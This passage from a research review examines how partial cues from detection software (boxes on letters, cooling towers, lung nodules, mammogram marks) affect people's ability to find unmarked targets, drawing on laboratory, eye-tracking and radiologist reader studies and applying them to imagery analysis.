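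Other workers saw blue boxes that they believed came from a machine-learning model. The researchers set the model's "accuracy", the share of images on which its output was right, between 50% and 95%. This measure differs from both hit rate and cue precision; the 50% model, for example, marked 44% of the targets. The model's errors were misses, false alarms, and boxes on the wrong letter in images that contained a target.

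People judged 87% of the images correctly with the 50% model and 97% with the 95% model, compared with 80% unaided. This comparison makes the weaker models look more helpful than they were, because the unaided group came from a less select pool of workers. In later experiments that drew on the wider pool, people with a 70% model mostly scored between 80% and 86%.

People using better models were also worse at catching the models' errors. They caught 66% of the 70% model's misses and 52% of the 90% model's, though each person saw only four such images with the 90% model. Among users of the 50% model, those who overestimated its accuracy judged 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly.

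A third experiment varied the mix of errors. The table shows how many errors people caught when the model was right on 90% of the images and made 12 errors in all.

| Model's errors | Model misses caught | Model false alarms caught |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | 37% | – |
| 8 misses, 4 false alarms | 26% | 50% |
| 6 misses, 6 false alarms | 36% | 62% |
| 4 misses, 8 false alarms | 44% | 89% |
| All false alarms | – | 64% |

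In sets that mixed the two kinds of error, people caught more of each kind when more of the errors were false alarms. Matzen and colleagues think these obvious mistakes kept people alert. Only the trend in catching false alarms was statistically reliable, and the results from groups that saw only one kind of error do not fully fit it.

Model misses were harder to catch than false alarms because they took more work. A person could reject a false box by checking one letter, but had to search all ten to catch a miss, with no hint that anything was wrong. Response times support this explanation. People who accepted a false box answered quickly, apparently without checking it, while those who overlooked an unmarked target took about as long as those who found it, which suggests that many of them had searched and failed. The targets were also hard to find, since unaided people missed a quarter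 of them.

Telling people to watch for targets that the model had missed made no detectable difference to how many of them they caught, which was about 31%. It helped more to tell people that correctly identifying the images without a target mattered most. With the 70% model, they then caught 51% of the model's misses, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. This instruction seems to have made people search the unboxed images before calling them empty, although it sounds as if it should have the opposite effect. An instruction about what to do with an unmarked image may therefore work better than a warning about the software.

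These low catch rates probably overstate how much the boxes harmed people who were trying. The researchers excluded anyone who judged fewer than 60% of the images correctly. In the unaided experiment, that removed workers who clicked without looking, but in the later experiments, a worker who copied a model that was 70% or 90% accurate would have passed. Eleven people clearly did something like this. They were in the group with a 90% accurate model whose only errors were false alarms, and they accepted all or nearly all of those false alarms.

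### Cooling towers and expertise

The Sandia team also tested a task closer to imagery analysis. Nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, partly involve searching photographs for signs of nuclear facilities. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues showed people photographs and asked whether each one contained a cooling tower with the curved, narrow-waisted shape common at power stations. Smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam served as distractors. The mock detector was right on 80% of the images.

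Online workers gained the most from correct boxes, but did worse with a wrong output, whether a false alarm or a miss, than with no help. With letters, anyone who looked inside a false box could see that it was wrong, but people who were unsure what a cooling tower looked like tended to defer to the software. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) also compared the two kinds of task in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, and concluded that researchers should test detectors in the setting where people will use them, especially if the targets are ill-defined.

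A small group of nuclear specialists at Sandia also benefited from correct outputs, and wrong outputs did them no measurable harm. This is encouraging for trained analysts, but the group was small enough that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance. The specialists were also looking for something they knew well, and Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment.

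Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detection thresholds low because, they argue, people can dismiss a false box more easily than they can find an unmarked target. The letter experiments support this, but most of their images contained targets. When targets are rare, a lower threshold mostly adds false boxes, and the novices in the cooling-tower task and one of the mammogram groups often accepted them. The advice suits readers who can recognise a false alarm at a glance and have time to check the extra boxes.

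### Simulated errors and months of real work

These experiments can establish cause because none of them used a real detector. The targets that a real detector misses are often harder to see, but Matzen and colleagues matched their images so that marked and unmarked targets appeared in the same places and shades. If people find fewer of the unmarked targets, the missing box must be responsible. Comparing these people with others who never saw boxes can then show whether the boxes helped people find marked targets, made them miss more unmarked ones, or both. This comparison depends on how well the groups are matched, and in several of these studies the match was poor.

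The same control removes many of the conditions analysts work under. The letter experiments lasted 120 images, and even the volunteers who searched 5,000 mammograms did so in five sessions, often taking less than a second per image. They had no professional training, and missing a target had no consequences for them. These experiments were too short to show whether an analyst who uses one detector for months learns where it fails and searches those places harder, or sees it succeed so often that they stop checking.

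Measuring the miss rate for uncued targets in the workplace would be slow. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe needed six months to insert their 50 cancer cases without disrupting the clinic. A detector that marked 80% of them would have left only ten uncued, too few to tell a 20% miss rate from a 40% one.

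## Laboratory experiments on images with several targets

Each image in the mammogram and letter experiments contained at most one target, but vehicles, aircraft and tumours often appear in groups. If a detector marks only some members of a group, subsequent-search misses (failures to find a further target after the first) could add to any harm caused by the missing marks.

### From chest films to letters on a screen

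Tuddenham described the problem in 1962, and Smith discussed it in a 1967 book on diagnostic error. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, about 30 years passed before anyone tested Tuddenham and Smith's explanation that satisfied searchers stop looking.

Around 1990, Berbaum and his co-workers established the standard method. They took chest radiographs that showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. The nodule was the only difference between the two versions, so it had to be the cause if readers detected the real abnormality less well in the copy.

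In 2010, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff found the same effect in people with no medical training. Volunteers searched for Ts among Ls, and some displays contained both a dark, conspicuous T and a faint one. The volunteers were more likely to miss the faint T after finding the dark one, so the effect is not limited to radiologists or X-rays. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff later proposed the neutral name "subsequent search misses".

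### How to measure the effect

A fair test compares the hit rate for one particular target in the same image with and without another target present. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows how a reasonable-looking alternative gives misleading results. The paper's numbers can be applied to imagery. Suppose analysts look at 1,000 images, each with a conspicuous launcher and a faint truck. They find 90% of the launchers and 65% of the trucks, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. When they find both, they find the launcher first 80% of the time.

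| What the analysts find | Images |
|---|---|
| Launcher first, then truck | 468 |
| Truck first, then launcher | 117 |
| Launcher only | 315 |
| Truck only | 65 |
| Neither | 35 |

The analysts find 650 of the 1,000 trucks, just as they would if there were no launchers. However, many laboratory studies counted only the trials on which people found the conspicuous target first. That leaves 783 images here, and the analysts find the truck in 468 of them, or 60%. This looks like a loss of 5 percentage points from the 65% for trucks on their own. But the calculation leaves out 182 images in which the analysts found the truck first or found only the truck, and the truck tended to be easy to see in those images.

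How often people find both targets is also a misleading measure. In the example, people find both 58.5% of the time, again with no real effect. In *Great expectations*, an experiment on search instructions, two groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of the time) but differed in their subsequent-search misses, because the measure of those misses also depends on how well each group finds single targets.

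The correction can change the conclusion. In two experiments by Becker and colleagues, 59 students searched for Ts and Os among similar letters. The usual calculation showed a significant subsequent-search-miss effect for both letters, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared the results with those expected if the two finds were independent. In another team's data on dark and faint Ts, the correction roughly halved the effect. Subsequent-search misses are therefore real in at least some tasks, but many of the older laboratory estimates are probably too high.

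Caution may account for some of these misses. Adamo and colleagues report that in the early film experiments, readers found fewer abnormalities but raised as many false alarms as before. In later experiments with computed radiographs, false alarms fell too, which suggests that readers had become more reluctant to report anything.

### Do people stop early?

The first tests gave evidence against early stopping as the cause of missed targets. In 1991, Berbaum and his co-workers found that radiologists spent about as long on radiographs with two abnormalities as on those with one, although adding a nodule made them miss more of the other abnormalities. But Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that this total includes time spent examining and reporting the first find, which can hide a shorter search. A later experiment with chest CT scans, which radiologists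 read as a stack of slices, illustrates this. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

Hollingworth and colleagues therefore measured searching and reporting separately. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, with a conspicuous face, a faint face or both. Sixty online volunteers found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those that appeared with a conspicuous face. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found the conspicuous one. In a smaller version with 18 radiologists, the share of faint faces found fell from 68.5% to 50.0% when a conspicuous face was also present, but each radiologist saw only six scenes of each type.

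This is good evidence that people stop early, but weaker evidence that stopping early causes most of the misses. Volunteers who searched longer after a first find tended to lose less, but the correlation was −0.32, so search time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people. Some of the early stopping was also sensible, because a third of the scenes with a conspicuous face contained a faint one, compared with half of the scenes without.

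Expectations seem to affect how long people search. After people found a first target, Stothart and Brockmole interrupted them to ask whether they expected another, and those who expected one tended to search longer.

### Do people look for more of the same?

Berbaum and his co-workers also suggested that finding one abnormality prepares readers to see similar ones and makes them more likely to overlook different ones. Biggs and his co-workers tested this idea with simulated baggage images and nearly 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when both targets had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed the fewest when the targets were identical, such as two pistols.

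However, people still missed some second targets after finding an identical one, so a preference for similar targets cannot fully explain the misses. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because most laboratory studies used the older calculation, whose bias can differ between conditions. Becker and colleagues designed their T and O experiments to look for this preference but found no subsequent-search misses.

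### Does the first find use up attention and memory?

Cain and Mitroff tested whether people miss a second target because they are still holding the first in working memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first vanished after they found it than when it stayed on the screen. In a follow-up, the search ended when people found one target, and the same display returned a few trials later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they found single targets. Both results fit the memory explanation, but removing the first target also means people can't look at it again, and repeating the display lets them start a new search.

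Other experiments point to a brief lapse in attention. People were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after reaching the first. This is about the same interval at which people tend to miss the second of two items in a rapid sequence, an effect called the attentional blink. Distractors close to a target also made people miss it more often when they had already found another, but made no difference when it was the only target.

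Where people look also suggests that they miss second targets for several reasons. In letter displays, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. In one chest-radiograph experiment, radiologists looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so stopping early cannot explain those misses. Adamo and colleagues propose that the first find temporarily becomes the searcher's mental template for a target. This would favour similar targets and use up memory, and both effects would fade as the search went on. The theory would connect the existing findings but is largely untested.

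### When a cue marks only some of the targets

Very few experiments have cued only some of the targets people were looking for. Two experiments with radiologists and two doctoral projects come closest.

Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, gave 16 readers 57 chest radiographs, half of which showed various real abnormalities. The readers saw each radiograph once with a simulated nodule and once without. A simulated CAD system marked every added nodule and nothing else. Readers accepted or rejected the marked spot before describing anything else.

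The marks helped readers report more nodules than in an earlier experiment without CAD (49 compared with 43). But readers still detected the other abnormalities less well when there was a nodule. The area under the ROC curve for these abnormalities fell from 0.68 without a nodule to 0.65 with a marked one. This area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

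The marks and the nodules always appeared together, so this fall does not show what the marks did by themselves. To examine that, Berbaum and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier experiments without marks and found no significant difference in the size of the effect. The experiment had only 16 readers, so this comparison does not rule out that the marks made the effect somewhat larger or smaller. Compared with the earlier experiments, readers seemed to require more evidence before reporting an unmarked abnormality, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers may have searched less for these abnormalities.

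In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) had 15 trainee radiologists read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. When the trainees read the scans again with simulated CAD marks on the nodules, they detected nodules much better and the unmarked abnormalities no worse. However, having seen the scans before may have offset some harm from the marks. The trainees had also shown no subsequent-search misses for nodules in the first session, perhaps because they found so few nodules even in scans with no other abnormality.

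The doctoral projects used tasks closer to military work. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) had people play a video game that involved watching over a scene and clicking on threats. Cues could mark the common threats but never a rare one. In the first experiment, everyone played with and without cues and encountered the rare threat repeatedly. Cues produced only a trend towards missing it. In the second, the rare threat appeared once, and people with cues missed it more often than people without them, even when the cues were uninformative. A virtual-reality version gave similar results for informative cues, but uninformative ones did little harm. The first experiment may have found less harm because people who have already encountered a rare threat know to look for it.

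Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, also combined a routine target that was sometimes cued with an important but less expected target that was never cued. Across experiments on a desktop display, on an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality, cues made the search for the routine target more efficient, and there was only a trend towards missing the important one.

In both projects, the uncued target differed from the cued ones in how often people expected it. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes such misses from the usual subsequent-search miss, in which the second target is typically the same kind as the first. The projects are therefore a better guide to whether an analyst confirming boxed trucks will miss a missile battery than to whether they will miss another truck.

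A full test would show people the same faint target alone, beside an unmarked second target, and beside a second target marked with a box. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of the second target, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the box.

### Convoys and airfields

Applying these findings to clustered military targets requires inference. If a detector marks 90% of vehicles and its misses are independent, it will leave at least one vehicle unmarked in about 65% of ten-vehicle convoys, but it will almost never leave a whole convoy unmarked. Analysts would therefore usually encounter an uncued vehicle after finding several cued ones in the same image, the situation that produces subsequent-search misses.

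The uncued vehicles are probably also the ones analysts are most likely to miss. In the forest experiment, volunteers found 95% of the conspicuous faces whether or not there was a second face, so a second face reduced detection only of the faint ones. Detectors often miss faint targets too. Vehicles parked close together add clutter around one another, and an analyst moving quickly from box to box may look at an unmarked vehicle during the half second after finding another.

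Analysts are somewhat less likely to miss trucks in a convoy, because they expect trucks to travel in groups and the remaining trucks resemble those already found. If the trucks are evenly spaced, a gap can show where to look for a missing one. But when the detector has drawn boxes around a row of trucks, analysts may assume it has found them all, especially if it is usually right.

An airfield with mixed targets is probably riskier than one with a single type of target. A detector trained on aircraft may draw boxes around twenty of them and leave a camouflaged air-defence launcher unmarked. The launcher would be faint and look unlike the aircraft the analyst had just confirmed, and the analyst might not expect it. Missing one aircraft out of twenty may hardly change a report on the airfield's activity, but missing the launcher could endanger a pilot.

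Cain and Mitroff's experiment suggests that hiding or dimming each vehicle once the analyst has confirmed it might reduce misses. Adamo and colleagues call for research on removing marked items from view. In a convoy, though, hiding the confirmed trucks would also hide the spacing that helps an analyst notice a gap.

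## Eye-tracking studies of where people look when cued

A count of misses cannot show whether a reader overlooked an uncued target or saw it and dismissed it. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues could only guess which had happened with their mammogram readers, and the experiments on rare cancers by Kunar and colleagues had the same limitation. The difference matters for display design because software that shows which ground is still unsearched could help an analyst who never looks at the unboxed vehicle by the treeline, but it won't help one who looks at the vehicle and takes it for a bush.

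### What gaze records can settle

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where on the screen a person is looking, 30 to 1,000 times a second in the studies below. Researchers group these measurements into fixations, the brief pauses in which people take in detail, and draw a region around each target. A miss counts as a search error if the person never fixated within the target's region, and otherwise as a recognition or decision error.

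Researchers have to judge how large the region should be. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman point out in *Errors in Visual Search* that looking two degrees away from a target (about a thumb's width at arm's length) may be close enough to identify a clear target but not a faint one. With a fixed cut-off, some faint targets will count as "looked at" when the reader had no real chance of recognising them. Search errors on uncued targets, which are often faint, could then be misclassified as recognition errors.

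A study also needs gaze records for the same uncued target with the detector on and off to show the effect of a missing box. Most studies instead report averages over whole images, such as the share of the image that people looked at.

### Letters hidden in noise

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers as they searched for a letter hidden in cloudy visual noise. A simulated detector marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved discriminability overall, but volunteers missed more of the unmarked targets than of equivalent targets shown without the detector. Volunteers with the marks also looked at a smaller share of the image.

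The narrower search seems to explain the extra misses, but volunteers in a second experiment also looked at less of the image without missing measurably more unmarked targets. In that experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was rather than where to look.

Half the images in that work contained a target. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested whether marks from a detector do more harm when targets are rarer. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, thirty students searched images modelled on mammograms for a T among Ls and imperfect Ts, with and without marks. The target appeared in either 50% or 10% of the images. The students were much less likely to report a target that the detector had missed, and the difference was larger at 10%.

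Drew and colleagues tracked eye movements, but the explanation they suggest is about how people decide. People who expect the detector to mark most targets may demand more evidence before reporting anything unmarked. In a second experiment, with 31 new participants, the detector's output appeared only after a participant had selected a place, so an unselected place never looked "unmarked". The detector's misses did no measurable harm, which fits this explanation. However, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that Drew and colleagues compared each kind of display only with no detector, not with the other kind.

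### Two mammography studies

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists searched less of each mammogram when they used AI software, and judged the mammograms better. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, both with and without the software, which scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

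| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Readers' hit rate | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Readers' false-alarm rate | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of breast area looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The AUC measures how well the radiologists' suspicion ratings separate cancer cases from healthy ones. Its rise and the changes in the area searched and the time spent looking at the cancer were statistically significant, but the other differences in the table were not. The radiologists didn't look at the cancers any sooner, so the software probably helped them more with judging cancers than with finding them.

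The search was more efficient on average, as Gommers and colleagues say, but readers could still have done worse on any cancers that the software missed.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied how readers perform on cancers that detection software misses. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial software. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and on those the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% unaided (ten of the 14) to 39% with it (five or six).

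Eye movements on these cases changed far less. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the software and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened slightly in one group of cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues report this for healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers.

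The changes in the eye-tracking data look too small to explain the drop, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* presents them as the explanation. If hits fell in proportion to the number of fixations, a hit rate of 71% would fall to about 66%. Even a fall as large as the reduction in area that Gommers and colleagues measured, about a seventh, would take it only to 61%. The readers may have looked at many of the missed cancers and judged them differently. They may also have looked in different places, which a rate of fixations would not show. Counting how often they looked at each cancer they missed would distinguish these possibilities.

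Everyone read unaided first, so another possible explanation is that readers were more cautious about reporting cancer the second time. Their false-alarm rate on the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked also fell, from 79% to 61%. By the signal detection formulas, a general rise in caution large enough to produce that fall would lower a hit rate of 71% to about 51%, which is more than half of the drop in hits. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the false alarms may instead have fallen because the software showed a suspicion score with each mark and low scores reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, six of the ten readers reported a cancer unaided, and two did so with the software. General caution would also have reduced hits on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly, while a higher standard only for unmarked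 places would not.

The choice of cases also affects how to interpret the 32-point drop. The software missed 35% of the cancers in this set and correctly cleared only 30% of the healthy cases, so a clear result was no evidence that a case was healthy. Readers would have had no reason to become stricter about unmarked places if they had known this, but they presumably treated the software as they would in a clinic, where it is usually right. The drop is good evidence that experienced readers can lose many targets when software fails, but a poor estimate of how many they lose in ordinary work, where some extra strictness would be justified.

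### Individual readers who follow the boxes

Cues sometimes widen the search instead of narrowing it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which showed a lung nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes to imitate a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and chose at random which nodules to leave unmarked. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists first looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

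The radiologists always read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so part of the extra time may have come from getting used to the task. Coverage is also not comparable with that in the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze path crossed, which gave values between 47% and 86%, while Gommers and colleagues counted only the area around fixations.

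The average also hides very different readers. The counts below follow from the percentages that Matsumoto and colleagues report.

| | Marked nodules found, of 96: without boxes | With boxes | Unmarked nodules found, of 24: without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 67 | 80 | 14 | 17 |
| Reader 2 | 79 | 95 | 16 | 2 |
| Reader 3 | 61 | 82 | 11 | 13 |

All three readers found more of the marked nodules. Together they found 41 of 72 unmarked nodules when reading without boxes and 32 when reading with them, but the entire drop came from Reader 2, whose answers matched the boxes on 95% of the images. The other two found slightly more unmarked nodules with boxes than without, perhaps because they searched for longer.

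Reader 2's gaze suggests that at least some of the lost nodules were seen and dismissed. The figures come from an appendix to the 2025 preprint by Matsumoto and colleagues. The labels of the two sessions seem to be swapped there, because the figures for correctly boxed images match the main results only if the labels are switched. With the labels corrected, Reader 2 took a median of 4 seconds over healthy images without a box, compared with 17 seconds for the same images when the detector was off. But on unboxed images that contained a nodule, Reader 2 took about 12 seconds with the detector on and looked at more of the lungs than with it off. Something in these images apparently held the reader's attention, yet the answer was still usually "no nodule". Only eight such images had usable recordings, all from this one reader.

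### How much time false boxes take

A box in the wrong place could also harm the search by drawing looks that might otherwise have found a target. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked doctors' gaze while software drew boxes around possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel. During 42 procedures by nine experienced doctors, the software produced 817 false boxes, or 2.8 a minute. The doctors' gaze moved towards 65% of them. The typical false box lasted about a quarter of a second, but those that attracted a doctor's gaze held it for 1.1 seconds.

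These figures imply that the doctors spent about 2 seconds of every minute, or 3% of the time, looking at false boxes. That is a small direct loss, though a polyp may pass out of view in those seconds. The 65% is probably too high, because Luo and colleagues counted any eye movement towards the box that lasted a tenth of a second, and some of those movements would have happened without the box. In a still image, the target stays on the screen while the reader checks a false box, so the lost time matters less unless the reader is working to a deadline.

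### Boxes on every candidate

Two further studies used boxes to mark nearly everything that might be a target. Both show how the boxes affect eye movements, but neither measures how much worse people do at finding a target that isn't cued.

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) asked 120 volunteers to find people carrying weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, at most three of them armed. The software drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around those it classified as unarmed. It dropped boxes with a confidence below 0.8, so a few people may have had no box, but the results do not separate them from the rest.

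With the software's boxes, volunteers were usually looking at an armed person by their third fixation and raised fewer false alarms, but they did not make significantly fewer search errors. They had 20 minutes to search as many scenes as they could, and those who started with a lower hit rate than the software used the boxes to work faster. This weaker group's d′ was 2.42 alone and 2.62 with the boxes, still below the software's 2.78, so they would have done better by copying the software. The stronger volunteers improved from 2.84 alone to 3.13 with the boxes, which also exceeded the software's score.

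The blue boxes carried a risk that ordinary cues do not, because a blue box around an armed man labels him as harmless. An analyst who sees an unboxed truck may still wonder whether the detector missed it. Deza and colleagues did not report how often volunteers found armed people in blue boxes.

Li and colleagues had students look for a T among 24 letters on a noisy background. On some displays, a yellow square surrounded every letter, so the squares gave no information about which one was the target. In two experiments with 20 students each, the squares reduced misses of the faintest Ts but did not reliably change misses of clearer ones. Students often never looked close to the faint letters unless the squares were present. When the squares were present, most of the remaining misses of faint Ts were recognition errors. In one experiment, the squares slowed the search for clearer targets.

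The result supports Becker and colleagues' proposal that people pass over objects too faint to attract inspection. It also suggests that boxing many candidates can prevent some search errors even if the software cannot distinguish targets from other candidates. But the experimenters knew where every letter was, and a real detector would probably leave some of the faintest candidates unboxed.

### When a narrower search is worthwhile

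Looking at less of an image is efficient if the reader gives up only looks that were unlikely to find anything and uses the time to improve a difficult judgement. The radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues seem to have done this. An extra second on a suspicious patch of tissue can change the decision, whereas an analyst gains nothing by looking longer at a boxed aircraft in plain view.

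Suppose an unaided analyst finds 60% of the targets that a detector misses, and searching a seventh less ground lowers this in proportion, to about 51%. Under the break-even formula, if the detector marks 90% of all targets, a gain of one percentage point on the marked ones makes up for the loss. If it marks 65%, as in the test set that Taib and colleagues used, the gain has to be nearly five points. A loss of 32 points on unmarked targets would require a gain of about 4 points with the better detector and 17 with the worse one.

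Assuming a proportional loss probably overstates the loss of ordinary targets, because experienced analysts presumably stop searching the least promising ground first. It may understate the loss of targets that an opponent has hidden, because these are likely to be on that ground.

Measures of coverage will not detect the problem if the analyst looks at the target and rejects it, as Reader 2 may have done. Image-viewing software could record which parts of a scene an analyst displayed at a useful magnification, and so identify targets that were never displayed that way. An eye tracker would still be needed to determine whether the analyst looked at the targets that were.

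## Radiologist reader studies of cancers the software did not mark

In a reader study, radiologists judge images whose diagnosis the researchers already know, usually with and without software. The researchers can then count misses separately for cancers the software marked and cancers it did not. Several of these studies found that readers missed more of the unmarked cancers when they used the software. Estimates of the increase range from about 5 percentage points to more than 30, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the cases and readers.

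### Tumours outside the circle

Early evidence came from chest X-rays on which researchers, not software, drew the marks. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, showed four trainee radiologists where to look and then flashed an image for a fifth of a second, too briefly for an eye movement. Half the images had a circle around that location. The trainees had to say whether that area contained a tumour and whether there was another just outside it.

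The circle raised the hit rate for tumours inside it from 59% to 81% and lowered the rate for tumours outside it from 35% to 18%. False alarms outside barely changed (16% and 15%), so the trainees had not simply become more cautious there. They reported outer tumours equally often whether or not they had reported one inside, so these were not subsequent-search misses. The circle seems to have reduced what they took in from its surroundings at a single glance. In a related experiment with ten trainees, blanking out most of the surrounding image improved performance when there was no circle and made no difference when there was one.

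The loss in detection outside the circle was about 14 tumours in 80 judgements, and the fall in the area under the ROC curve for the outer zone was not statistically significant. Krupinski and colleagues mention photointerpretation as a task with similarly camouflaged targets, but an imagery analyst has time to look away from a box and search the rest of the scene.

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) tested seven radiologists on 120 mammogram cases with and without software marks. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did better with the most accurate marks than with none, and their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. They also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

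This seems to conflict with the letter experiments at Sandia, where people caught more of the targets a weak model missed than of those a strong model missed. One possible reason is that a person can reject a false box around a letter at a glance, while a radiologist has to study each marked patch of tissue. Four times as many false marks may therefore leave less attention for the rest of the image.

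### Twenty cancers that CAD missed

The most detailed study of uncued cancers grew out of the 50-reader British trial. The trial's organisers wanted to know whether radiographers and other less qualified readers, using CAD, could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each mammogram. CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed.

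The researchers tried to hide the change from the readers, who might otherwise have used the software differently. The new set was the same size as each set in the trial and had almost as many correctly marked cancers. Twenty readers from the trial read it with CAD and recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. For seven of the nine cancers on films without any marks, at least 18 of the 20 readers did not recall the woman.

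Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison without CAD, but the low hit rate could have meant either that the marks misled readers or that the cancers were hard to see. They therefore asked 19 other readers to judge the same films unaided, and this group recalled 68% of the cancers. Six of the group's most experienced members then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram.

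| | Cancers | Hit rate without CAD | Hit rate with CAD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 30 | 68% | 52% | −16 |
| Visible cancers | 24 | 73% | 61% | −12 |
| Visible, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| Visible, marks only in the wrong places | 9 | 67% | 55% | −12 |
| Visible, no marks | 5 | 54% | 33% | −21 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for correctly marked cancers. However, the largest difference is based on five cancers. The average reader recalled 2.7 of them without CAD and 1.7 with it, so one unusual film could change the result substantially.

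### Did CAD cause the extra misses?

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with CAD had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the unaided group had six of each. (The rest were radiographers.)

The readers with CAD may also have been more cautious than those without it. They recalled fewer of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which missing marks cannot explain, and fewer healthy women. Alberdi and colleagues give average false-alarm rates of 14% without CAD and 10% with it, although their breakdown by type of case implies about 12% and 7%. By the signal detection formulas, a general rise in caution of that size would lower the hit rate on the wrongly marked cancers from 67% to between 54% and 59%, about what the CAD group scored. It would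 lower the hit rate on the unmarked cancers from 54% to between 41% and 46%, well above the CAD group's 33%.

This calculation is rough, and CAD may itself have caused the caution. But it suggests that the evidence for a specific effect of missing marks comes from the films with no marks. On the wrongly marked films, a general difference between the groups could explain the whole loss.

Readers had some reason to be more cautious about recalling unmarked films, because only 5 of those 27 films showed a visible cancer, compared with 24 of all 60. A reader who discriminated as well as the unaided group and adjusted perfectly for the absence of marks would have recalled roughly 23% to 30% of the visible unmarked cancers, slightly fewer than the CAD group did. By this standard, the fall to 33% is not evidence that readers relied too much on the absence of marks, even though they missed cancers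 they could have found.

The readers could not have known these proportions. They had learned about CAD in the trial, where between 8% and 25% of the unmarked films in each set were cancer cases. In the new set, a third were, counting the invisible cancers. An unmarked film was therefore more likely to be a cancer case than their experience suggested. The overall drop of 16 points is also a poor guide to ordinary screening, because CAD misses a much smaller share of cancers there than it did in this set.

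### Less search or a change of mind

Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers both searched for less time and dismissed findings the software had not marked. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites direct observations of such dismissals. Hartswood and his co-workers watched readers use CAD and saw some treat a missing mark as evidence against recalling a woman, which the device's labelling specifically warned against.

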